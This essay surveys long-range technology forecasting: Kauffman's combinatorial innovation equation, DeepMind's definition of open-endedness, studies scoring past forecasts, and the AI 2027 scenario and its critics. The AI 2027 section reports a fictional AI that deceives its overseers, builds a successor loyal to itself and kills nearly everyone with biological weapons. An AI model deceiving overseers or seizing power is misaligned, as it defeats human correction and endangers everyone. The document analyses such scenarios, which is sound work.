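Kauffman thinks nobody can foresee which innovations will come, but he has helped develop an equation for the speed of innovation. It's based on the *adjacent possible*, meaning whatever people could make next from what already exists. *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues, 2018), which Kauffman co-wrote, gives the example of the aeroplane, a combination of the glider and the internal combustion engine.

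The simplest version uses only pairs. If there are M items, there are M(M − 1)/2 pairs. Suppose 1 percent of the pairs yield a new item in each period:

new items = 0.01 × M(M − 1)/2

Twenty items form 190 pairs, so they gain about 2 new items, or 10 percent. Two hundred items form 19,900 pairs and gain about 199, which almost doubles the stock. Ten times as many items produce about a hundred times as many new ones. Starting from 20, growth looks modest for a while and then becomes enormous:

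| Period | Items |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 5 | 35 |
| 10 | 110 |
| 13 | about 800 |
| 15 | about 87,000 |
| 16 | about 38 million |

Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, study the general form, which allows combinations of any size:

M(t+1) = M(t) × (1 − μ) + Σ αᵢ × C(M(t), i), summed from i = 2 to M(t)

Here μ is the fraction of items that fall out of use in each period, C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of M, and αᵢ is the share of those combinations that succeed. If every combination succeeds and nothing falls out of use, 2 items become 3, then 7, then 127, then about 10³⁸.

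Obsolescence prevents the explosion only above a critical rate, where everything eventually disappears. Below that rate, the explosion still comes, usually without much delay. In another version, people also improve single items without combining them, and growth is smoothly exponential until the combinations dominate. The exponential phase shows almost no sign of the coming change, so one can't conclude from a long record of steady economic growth alone that it will continue.

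Koppl and colleagues fitted a version of the equation to world output from AD 1 to 2015, allowing combinations of up to four goods and starting with as few as 50 kinds. They argue that the Industrial Revolution needed no special cause, such as English institutions or Protestant religion, because people who kept tinkering would have reached a takeoff sooner or later. Their model offers a single mechanism for the acceleration that Hanson had divided into separate growth modes. But *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2019) notes that an ordinary model could produce the same curve if the rate of innovation rose over a century or two because something changed the world economy. Historians who believe in special causes think this is what happened.

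The equation also lets the same pair produce something new in every period, so the glider and the engine could go on yielding inventions forever. When Cortês and colleagues correct for this repetition in the case where every combination works, growth is only slightly slower. But if 1 percent of combinations work and each pair gets only one chance, 20 items grow to about 22 and then stop, because each new item forms only about 20 new pairs, which yield a fifth of an item on average. At that success rate, growth takes off only if there are about 51 items at the start. The forecast of an explosion therefore depends partly on how often people succeed with a combination that has failed before. They sometimes do, because materials and knowledge improve, but nobody has a good estimate of how often.

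Koppl and his co-authors decline to predict a singularity. They recall that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an accelerating curve to the world's population and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The growth rate began to fall within about a decade of the article, and the population on that date was a little over 8 billion.

Even if the equation is correct, it predicts only the pace of innovation. The twenty-first item might be a vaccine or a machine gun, and the arithmetic would be the same, so the equation gives no reason to expect superintelligence in particular. It also misses innovations that add no new item, like the book-copying business in Tokyo, and these may be very common. *A Holistic, Non-algorithmic View of Cultural Evolution* (2014) argues that innovations are very often new uses of old objects rather than recombinations.

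Kauffman's two ideas don't fit together easily. He and Roli write that there is "no combinatorics" for emerging uses, but the equation is almost entirely combinatorial. The best way to reconcile them is to treat the equation as a count of objects, regardless of how people use them. Read this way, it is a coarse-grained forecast, much like Kurzweil's forecast of computing power.

### Novelty that an observer can learn from

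Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define the idea by how well somebody can predict. The authors, who worked at Google DeepMind, consider a system that produces a series of things, such as a laboratory that publishes papers. An observer studies everything up to time t and predicts what the system will produce at a later time T. The error, written ℓ(t, T), measures how bad the prediction is. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

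- *Novelty.* For every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ for which the expected error ℓ(t, T′) is greater than ℓ(t, T). However much the observer has learned so far, something harder to predict is always on its way.
- *Learnability.* For any t′ between t and T, the expected error ℓ(t′, T) is smaller than ℓ(t, T). Seeing more of the series always improves the prediction of what comes later.

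Some invented errors for forecasts of technology show the pattern:

| Forecast made in | Error for 2000 | Error for 2010 | Error for 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 2000 | – | 3 | 6 |
| 2010 | – | – | 4 |

The errors rise along each row, which is novelty, and fall down each column, which is learnability.

A system is open-ended only if it keeps surprising an observer and the observer can learn from it. A television showing random static is unpredictable, but once a viewer has learned how the static is distributed, there is nothing more to discover. If someone keeps switching it to arbitrary new channels, the viewer is surprised every time, but the earlier channels don't help predict the next. Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. A series of new aircraft designs is open-ended for an engineering student, who is surprised by them and learns from them.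 A mouse would learn nothing from them, and an alien who knew far more about flight might not be surprised.

The paper's main example from AI is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. As it trained, it kept finding strategies that surprised expert players, who improved by studying them. Another system, AdA, learned to solve tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. It kept gaining new abilities for about a month of training and then began to level off, so the paper counts it as open-ended only over that period.

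The 2024 paper "Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" argues that any superhuman intelligence would have to be open-ended, because it would have to keep making discoveries. It also argues that the language models of the time were not open-ended, since developers trained them on fixed collections of data that an observer could in principle learn completely. It suggests adding trial-and-error learning, tasks that the models set themselves, and evolutionary search. Developers have since worked extensively on such methods, and AI systems now make new discoveries in mathematics, so the paper's assessment of language models no longer describes the leading systems.

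### What the definition means for forecasts

This sense of "open-ended" differs from Kauffman's. AlphaGo counts as open-ended in the DeepMind sense, even though every possible Go position could in principle be listed. So showing that technology is open-ended in this sense doesn't show that its possibilities are unlistable.

The definition also offers forecasters some encouragement, because if technology is learnable, forecasts improve as people see more of its history, so they are worth revising. Technology probably doesn't meet the strict learnability condition, because experience sometimes misleads. Someone who learned from the repeated disappointments of AI research in the 1970s and 1980s may have become worse at predicting the 2020s. Hughes and colleagues suggest a weaker condition, under which more history is unlikely to make a prediction worse.

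The observer has to choose what counts as an error, which is perhaps the most useful part of this account. One forecaster might predict only whether a dollar will buy more computing than it did ten years earlier. She would have been right in every decade since the 1950s and would have found nothing novel in the history of computers. Another might predict what people will use computers for, and would have been surprised repeatedly. Kurzweil resembles the first forecaster and Ihde the second, and they can both be right about the same history. Anyone who says that the future of technology is open should therefore specify which questions about it are open.

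Open-endedness also does not rule out every endpoint forecast. While AlphaGo was training, an observer could reasonably have predicted that it would beat stronger players, but not which moves it would play. MacIntyre's argument about the wheel is likewise compatible with a forecast of superintelligence.

The definition also makes Vinge's wall easier to understand. An average Go player can learn from a strong program only until its moves become so unusual that studying them no longer helps, though an expert might still benefit. If a superintelligence made discoveries that no human could follow, it would cease to be open-ended for humans, because they could no longer learn from it, however novel its discoveries were. The distance to the wall would then depend on the observer and on whether the system could explain its work. The paper recommends that developers build systems that human observers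 can keep learning from, for both safety and usefulness.

Past surprises can't establish that technology will remain open-ended, because the novelty condition must hold at all future times. AdA would have looked open-ended to anyone who watched only its first few weeks. Two centuries of unexpected inventions are as compatible with technology that levels off in 2100, the plateau that Bostrom thought unlikely to last, as with technology that stays open-ended.

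## How accurate long-range technology forecasts have been

Under Google DeepMind's definition, the distant future of an open-ended process is always harder to predict than its near future. Researchers can check whether technology has behaved this way because the target dates of many old forecasts have passed. Excluding forecasters who graded their own predictions, success rates for whole collections of forecasts range from 14 to 89 percent. Much of this variation comes from different criteria for what counts as a forecast and what counts as correct.

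### A hundred innovations by the year 2000

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely before the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had eight experts from industry and universities separately rate each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. About 45 percent of the forecasts passed, with an average rating of 2 or lower. Satellite broadcasts to home receivers and the pervasive use of computers in business were rated best, while human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst.

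Muehlhauser (2016) points out in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that there is no baseline for judging whether 45 percent is good, because no one polled other experts in the 1960s about the same hundred items.

Kahn and Wiener's confidence is easier to judge. They followed the list with 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range is odds of five to one in favour, or a probability of about 83 percent. If the first hundred were likelier than that, they should have expected at least 83 to come true, but only about 45 did. Muehlhauser also considers a more lenient reading, in which "very likely" meant roughly 65 to 90 percent, but they were overconfident even by that standard.

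### Fourteen percent and seventy-six percent

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, scored forecasts that named a year. They counted a forecast as successful if it missed the actual year of the event by no more than 30 percent of the forecast's length. A forecast made in 2000 about 2010, for example, succeeded if the event happened between 2007 and 2013. About 38 or 39 percent of forecasts reaching up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 percent of those reaching eleven years or more did, even though the rule gave longer forecasts a wider margin in years.

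Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of forecasts, and only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. The forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early. Scientific American concluded from Isaac Asimov's 1964 predictions that almost every technology takes longer than science-fiction writers imagine. The even split between early and late forecasts counts against that conclusion, though science-fiction writers may be less accurate than most forecasters.

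Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory reported a much higher figure in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 statements about ground warfare in 2020 from works of the 1990s, including an adventure novel. Ten senior army scientists made 637 judgements of the statements' accuracy, with partial credit for near misses. A statement counted as entirely true if, by 2020, anyone in any country had built and tested the system, put it on sale, or used it even experimentally. The average score was 0.76. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), Kott and Perconti presented the same result to NATO as evidence that long-range forecasts can guide research.

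The two studies' scoring rules would often give different results for the same forecast. Suppose that in 1999 someone predicted a laser-guided tank shell for 2020, and one country tested such a shell in 2005. Kott and Perconti would score this as a success. Under the other study's rule, the shell would have had to appear between about 2014 and 2026, so the forecast would fail because its predicted date was too late.

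Kott and Perconti also dropped statements that were too vague to assess and removed the caveats from the rest. Their list contains near-opposites. Some sources predicted aircraft with lasers powerful enough to destroy other aircraft, while another predicted no laser weapons on any ground or air vehicle. A planner reading all of them in 2000 could not have known which to believe, so the 0.76 reflects the accuracy of the collection better than that of any advice the planner could have followed.

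The 89 percent is their most generous measure, the share of statements that pointed to a line of research still active and promising. A prediction of fusion power by 2000 would count as a success. The measure doesn't show whether a predicted technology will exist, but it makes more sense for choosing research projects. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) also holds that a forecast can succeed without being accurate.

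Kott and Perconti describe a small study in which forecasters in 1981 considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions were right. Someone tossing a coin would get nine right on average, and 13 or more only about 5 percent of the time. The forecasters probably knew something, but 18 predictions are too few to show how much.

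### Kurzweil's marks

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains many predictions for 2009. In January 2010 he counted 108 of them and judged 102 correct or essentially correct. In the later *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147 and rated 115 entirely correct and another 12 essentially correct, meaning only a few years late. Together, these two groups make up the 86 percent he counts as correct.

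Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided Kurzweil's predictions into 172 separate claims and asked volunteers to rate them. In one group of nine, 42 percent of the ratings were true or weakly true and 46 percent were false or weakly false. In a second group, the figures were 30 percent and 57 percent. Armstrong later repeated the exercise with the book's predictions for 2019. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, only 24 percent were true or weakly true, and 52 percent were outright false. Many of the failures involved virtual reality. Kurzweil had expected, for example, phone calls with three-dimensional images so lifelike that people could mistake a caller for someone in the room.

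Forecasters tend to grade their own predictions generously. In *More on Technological Forecasting Accuracy*, a futurist rated 66 percent of his own group's forecasts correct and another 22 percent essentially correct. But some of the gap between Kurzweil's assessment of his predictions and the volunteers' assessment comes from how they counted. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer marked the first part false and the second true, which makes the forecast 50 percent correct if the parts count as separate predictions but a failure if they count as one.

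Loose wording makes a forecast's accuracy harder to judge. Kurzweil said in 2005 that computers would "disappear" by 2010, becoming so small that they would be part of people's clothing and surroundings. The journalist John Rennie objects in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* that if smartphones fulfil this prediction, it had already come true when Kurzweil made it, since some of his audience had smartphones in their pockets.

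### One telephone, two rules

Kurzweil also predicted that by 2009 people who spoke different languages would commonly use translation software to talk by phone. He reports that an iPhone app translating speech between Spanish and English came out in October 2009, and that such apps were popular by December.

The forecast is true under an availability rule like Kott and Perconti's, because the technology was on sale before the year ended, but false under a rule that also requires the word "commonly" to be met. An app a few months old had not changed how most people with no shared language made phone calls, and Samsung only began building live call translation into its main phones in 2024. The forecast is still false under the more lenient timing rule that Fye and colleagues used, which extends the deadline for a ten-year forecast for 2009 only to 2012.

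A forecast can be judged by when the technology can be sold or by when people commonly use it, and both rules are reasonable. An engineer deciding whether to work on speech translation would want to know when it could be sold, while the owner of a language school would want to know when people would use it. If 40 of Kurzweil's 147 predictions depend on a word like "commonly", the choice of rule can change the share counted as correct by up to 27 percentage points.

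In January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published predictions labeled "no earlier than" a date, "by" a date, or not in his lifetime, which he defined as after 2049. Each year he scores the ones that can be settled. The dates leave him much less room to reinterpret his predictions, although he still judges them himself.

### Inventions and their uses

Wise's study of predictions from 1890 to 1940 found that people foresaw technological changes better than their effects. A later collection points the same way. In 2022 Arb Research searched about a third of the nonfiction of Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein for predictions and scored them. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, gives the results for predictions reaching at least 30 years ahead. He separates predictions about what technology could do from the whole set, which also includes predictions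 about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Subtracting one from the other, and leaving out ambiguous cases, gives these figures:

| Writer | Right about technology alone | Right about its economic or cultural side |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| All three | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) |

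All three writers did better on the technology, so the difference is less likely to reflect just one man's interests. Some of Asimov's misses show why. He expected large solar power stations in the desert, which engineers could have built long before they became economically and politically practical. *Futurism's Track Record* similarly distinguishes knowing what is technically feasible from knowing which feasible things will sell.

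This is the best-supported of the critics' claims about prediction. Its evidence comes from samples decades apart, and it fits what MacIntyre and Ihde argued on other grounds. It also suggests that forecasts of which machines will exist deserve more trust than forecasts of how people will live with them, even when the same forecaster makes both.

### Distance and detail

It is less clear whether accuracy falls with distance. It did in the study by Fye and colleagues and in Kurzweil's case. His predictions from a single book went from 42 percent true at ten years (30 percent when marked by the harsher group) to 24 percent at twenty, though he may also have saved his bolder ideas for the later date. Yet the three science-fiction writers got 44 percent right at 30 years or more, and the military forecasts did even better at 20 to 30 years. Differences in results between studies mostly reflect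 the questions and the marking. Fye and colleagues also left out forecasts reaching more than 20 years ahead, so their 14 percent figure is weak evidence about a forecast made in 2005 for a date like 2045.

The accuracy of a forecast seems to depend about as much on its subject as on how far ahead it looks. Albright found that about 80 percent of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts in computing and communication were right, against less than half in other fields. Kott and Perconti's average accuracy scores were 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for those with mainly physical effects. Albright suggested that the computing forecasts did better because people in 1967 could already see computers getting steadily better and cheaper. This supports Kurzweil's view that the overall power of information technology is predictable.

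This record is weaker support for long-range forecasting than it looks, because the forecasts all covered decades in which computing kept getting cheaper. Anyone who predicted that trend was repeatedly right for the same reason. Kurzweil relied on it more than anyone, and still did badly when he predicted what people would do with the computers. For example, he expected schools in which software taught the lessons while teachers looked after motivation and well-being.

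Arb's scorers rated the difficulty of each prediction on a five-level scale. The top two levels were for predictions that were oddly detailed, ahead of the trend, or made with no trend to go on. Asimov got 48 percent of his difficult predictions right, slightly more than his overall rate, while Clarke got 58 percent and Heinlein got one out of 17. But the scorers knew how things had turned out, and few people would call a failed prediction "prescient", the name of the highest level. Some correct predictions may have been rated difficult partly because they were correct.

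None of these studies compares generic historical reasoning with endpoint forecasts. Kott and Perconti excluded statements such as "growing role of information" because nobody could score them, and they would have excluded Ihde's expectation that new devices will bring trade-offs for the same reason. These studies therefore don't support the critics' claim that their own method does better.

### What the scores leave out

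In hindsight, people can easily misjudge how hard a prediction was to make. In 1990 Kurzweil predicted portable computers that would connect people to libraries and information services around the world. This was less visionary than it sounds. Rennie points out that in 1987 the French were already using almost three million terminals to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers.

One remedy is to ask other people in advance what they expect. A commenter on Armstrong's assessment suggested asking non-experts which of Kurzweil's next predictions they agreed with, then comparing the results after ten years. Another reader recalled reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in high school and noting in the margins whether each prediction seemed right. If those notes still exist, they would be a better baseline than most published studies have.

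Fame also distorts the record. Karnofsky chose Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein because people remember them for their stories rather than their forecasts. Lons, a commenter, replied that good predictions in the stories may have helped make them famous. Selecting particular works can have a larger effect. In 2014 newspapers celebrated the accuracy of Asimov's 1964 essay about that year, but when Arb looked through more of his nonfiction, it found 23 correct long-range predictions and 29 wrong ones.

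Scoring forgotten forecasters as well would help, but it has been slow work. In early 2025, Spicer tried using language models for the scoring in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*. One model extracted 15 predictions from an Asimov article. Ten matched predictions that Arb had found, and the model gave seven of those the same score as Arb. An older model found between 6 and 17 predictions in the same article, depending on the run. Today's models are far more capable, so the work involved is no longer much of an excuse for studying only famous people, though someone still has to decide what counts as one prediction.

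Accuracy scores leave out the inventions that nobody predicted, which is their most serious omission for the question of open-endedness. If a forecaster lists ten inventions and eight arrive, the score is 80 percent whether the world produced ten important inventions in that time or a thousand. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they didn't count such misses, which they consider just as serious as false predictions because an army can lose to a weapon it never thought of. According to Scientific American, even Asimov failed to predict the Internet. A high score shows only that some of the things people listed were possible, so it is compatible with Kauffman's view that nobody can list what is coming.

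### Old dates for human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The predicted date was most often 15 to 25 years away. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and much like earlier predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that such predictions deserved little trust.

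That was reasonable advice about any single date. But in 2012 people could score only the dates that had passed, and all of those were wrong because nobody had built human-level AI. As with the repeatedly postponed dates for the singularity, this counted against the early timetables more than the later ones.

Fifteen to 25 years from 2012 is 2027 to 2037. Hassabis's estimate of October 2026 falls inside that range. After failing for decades, the usual guess may therefore be right for the people who made it around 2012. This would not be strong evidence of skill, because anyone who says "in about twenty years" every year will be right eventually.

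Sceptics' predictions should be scored too. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes two critics of AI, Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle, among its five cases. In 2010 Rennie reported that neuroscientists and AI researchers thought it highly unrealistic that a machine could pass as human by 2029, as Kurzweil had predicted. Kurzweil had bet the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that one would. By 2025, judges in five-minute text conversations were picking the language model GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the actual person. The bet requires two-hour interviews, so this didn't settle it, but the date no longer looks unrealistic.

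Kurzweil was wrong about the route, though, since he expected researchers to get there by reverse engineering the human brain.

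## Detailed AI scenarios and their critics, 2021–2026

Kurzweil predicted an endpoint but said much less about the events leading to it. In 2021 the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently complained about loose appeals to the "outside view", tried to describe those events. *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) gives a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that assumes the first one happened, and so on to 2026. He meant to continue until the story reached a singularity, extinction, utopia or some other end.

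He chose this method because authors usually choose a story's ending first and then arrange events to reach it. Writing forwards makes the author ask at each step what people would do next. This is only a partial safeguard, since an author who already expects a singularity can drift towards one in small steps.

### How *AI 2027* was made

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) applied the method at greater length. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI the year before. He and three co-authors wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They drew on more than a dozen tabletop role-playing exercises with hundreds of participants. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the text to make it more readable.

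The story follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain:

1. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research, because a company that automates its own research can pull ahead of its rivals.
2. In 2026 AI takes over much of the company's programming. China merges its AI projects into one, and early in 2027 its spies steal OpenBrain's best model.
3. By March 2027 OpenBrain has a system that programs better than any human, and runs huge numbers of copies.
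4. Later systems take over the research as well. Each helps to design the next, and superintelligence arrives around the end of the year.
5. Before that, staff find signs that the newest system is deceiving them. A committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using it.

The scenario adds a timetable and a geopolitical rival to I. J. Good's argument about machines that design better machines. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee carries on, the AI designs a successor that is loyal to the AI, and in 2030 the machines kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee returns to a model whose reasoning people can read and ends up with an obedient superintelligence, which leaves a very small group of people with enormous power.

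The authors did not all expect superintelligence in 2027. Lifland, a co-author, explains in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Alexander's own blog, Astral Codex Ten, says that this median had moved to 2028 by publication and that other authors' medians were later still. They kept 2027 partly because Kokotajlo still thought it was the most likely single year.

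The most likely year for an event can be well before the median year. Suppose a forecaster gives a breakthrough a 10 percent chance of coming in 2026, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028 and 12 percent in 2029, and spreads the rest thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the breakthrough has only a 30 percent chance of coming by the end of that year, and the median is 2029.

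### Why write a story that will be wrong?

Lifland told AXRP that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through a specific hypothesis in detail is still valuable, even if the hypothesis is unlikely. Someone who doubts *AI 2027* can say which step they think is wrong, which is hard to do with a bare prediction of superintelligence by 2045.

Kokotajlo gave a similar defence in 2021. He thought that writing down a concrete example often teaches the writer something, and he fully expected the real world to diverge quickly from his story. He challenged anyone who held that divergence against him to produce an equally detailed and more accurate story that they had written in 2021.

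That is a fair challenge to someone with a rival scenario, but less fair to Popper or Kauffman, who argue that nobody can write such a scenario reliably. They would have declined to write one, and the lack of a rival scenario does not show that the only one offered was any good.

The authors also wanted predictions they could check. They write a detailed trajectory, wait, see whether events are roughly following it, estimate how fast events are moving compared with the story, and adjust the remaining dates. This gives the detail a use after publication, but it works only if events are following the same path as the story at a different speed, and someone has to judge whether they are.

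### A year in the title

Critics complained that a vivid story hides how uncertain its authors are. Many readers naturally took the title *AI 2027* for a best guess, and when the authors published later dates, news reports treated the change as a retreat. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, replied that their estimates had shifted gradually and that people had misunderstood them. To reduce the confusion, they also changed their forecasting website to show Kokotajlo's settings first instead of Lifland's.

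The forecasters had published their uncertainty from the start, so the charge of concealment is too strong. But the story shows little of it. Both endings follow the same timetable until the autumn of 2027, so they reflect uncertainty about what people will decide but not about how fast the technology will move. The forecasters disagreed a lot about speed. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped to write the timeline forecast behind the scenario, had expected the arrival of superhuman programmers to take about three times as long as the other forecasters expected.

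### Curves that reach infinity

The scenario's dates came partly from a model of "time horizons". An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given success rate, usually 50 or 80 percent, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The model gave a lot of weight to the possibility that each doubling of the horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

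*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published by the blogger titotal in June 2025, attacked the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, infinitely many doublings take 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite in a little over four years. The starting point also makes little difference. Growing from one hour to about a thousand hours takes ten doublings, or 33 months, while starting from one minute takes about sixteen, or 41 months, so a starting horizon sixty times shorter adds only eight months.

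If the doubling time stays at five months, the ten doublings take 50 months. If each doubling is 20 percent shorter than the last, they take about 22 months. The total depends mostly on how much each doubling shortens, which nobody could measure well.

The authors admitted some errors, including a graph that showed the wrong curve, and built a new model. Lifland had already suspected that the old model had unknown faults. It gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, while his own median was 2030. By August 2026 the authors agreed that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses". Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other methods. One uses company revenue, and the other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

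The simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2 and that the excess over 1 doubled every five months. He put the uplift at 20 for an *Automated Coder*, a system so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19 to reach that level, which takes 4.2 doublings.

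Different estimates of the present give quite different answers:

| Uplift now | Time for the excess to double | Doublings needed | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (upper figure from a METR study) | 5 months | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo's median) | 5 months | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 4 (survey of Anthropic staff) | 3.5 months | 2.7 | May 2027 |

A forecast with a two-year range is much better than one from a model that can produce almost any date. Kokotajlo was also impressed that time horizons, uplift and revenue gave him nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same person chose the inputs for all three methods. The authors also admit that they may have unconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed their views.

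*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, later challenged the measurements themselves, using data on how staff at OpenAI and Google work with AI. Naam found that the length of real tasks AI completed inside OpenAI at an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario or METR's chart implied. Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real research is messier. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, where the evidence of acceleration is strongest, so his finding may not hold there. It is still a good reason to distrust dates based only on benchmark tasks.

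### Can a forecast start a race?

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described how a false rumour that a bank is failing can lead customers to withdraw their money, which then causes the bank to fail. Some critics thought *AI 2027* might work in the same way. Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, argued soon after publication that *AI 2027* made frightening outcomes more likely by making them look unavoidable and obscuring the points at which people could act.

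Suppose, for example, that a company's leaders value the outcome at 10 if they and their rival both go slowly, 8 if only they race, 3 if both race, and 0 if only the rival races. If they think the rival will go slowly with probability q, going slowly is worth 10q and racing is worth 8q + 3(1 − q), so going slowly is better only if q is above 60 percent. A story in which everybody races could lower q from 70 to 50 percent and start a race that both companies would have preferred to avoid.

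But in the story's race ending, the winners die along with everyone else, and leaders who believe that have no reason to race, whatever they expect their rival to do. So the story's effect depends on which parts readers believe. Someone who accepts the timetable and the Chinese threat but not the AI's deception will probably want to go faster.

The authors replied partly by describing ways to avoid the outcome they predicted. They included the slowdown ending and invited people to argue with the scenario. In 2026 they published *AI 2040: Plan A*, along with proposals for regulating AI in the United States.

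The evidence from 2026 is mixed. American and Chinese companies raced, but they were already racing before *AI 2027* appeared. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a voluntary slowdown. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed with it. Nobody has shown that *AI 2027* caused either the racing or the calls to slow down, though Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read it.

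### Who gains from talk of superintelligence?

Carrico thought that predictions of "The Future" served the people who sell it, and newer critics have made the same charge against AI companies. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that people who promise a machine paradise and those who fear a machine apocalypse both advertise the same product and distract from harms that companies are causing now. Warnings that a firm's software might end the world make the firm sound more valuable than reports that the software makes mistakes in legal documents. The idea of a race with China also gives companies a convenient argument for subsidies and light regulation.

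Kokotajlo and colleagues expected this. They open the scenario by saying that dismissing superintelligence as hype would be a grave mistake and that they do not want to hype AI themselves. Kokotajlo's record supports him. When he left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although this put most of his family's wealth at risk. The scenario also treats the concentration of power as a danger in its own right.

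Sincerity doesn't fully answer the charge, because an honest warning can still raise a share price. But the charge doesn't show that the warning is false either. A better test is whether the companies exaggerate compared with outsiders who have seen their data. On the important question of automated research, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, saw more acceleration than Anthropic had reported. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

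### Direction, timing and detail

More than a year before ChatGPT came out, Kokotajlo's 2021 essay correctly predicted that models would reason through intermediate steps, that developers would spend more computing power on each answer, that the United States would restrict exports of AI chips, and that training runs would cost $100 million. Its predicted dates were sometimes too late. It put the chip restrictions in mid-2024 and AI mastery of the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in late 2022. The essay also predicted a flood of effective AI propaganda, but the blog Second Thoughts quotes an *AI 2027* author conceding that such propaganda had been less effective than feared.

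This is an impressive record, but the graders were Kokotajlo himself, in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, and his later co-author Alexander. There is also a selection effect, since people pay attention to the essay because it did well, just as newspapers celebrated Asimov's best predictions about 2014. *AI 2027* is the fairer test because it was famous from the week it came out, before anyone knew how it would do.

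Here are some of its predictions beside what happened:

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
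| Gap between the best Chinese and American models, mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 4 months on one index |

*AI 2027* was mostly right that AI agents would appear in 2025, impress people in demonstrations and fail often in practice. It was also right that specialised programming agents would spread faster than personal assistants, and that companies would concentrate on automating their own research. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, admit that some of the correct statements were easy because they described things already true at publication.

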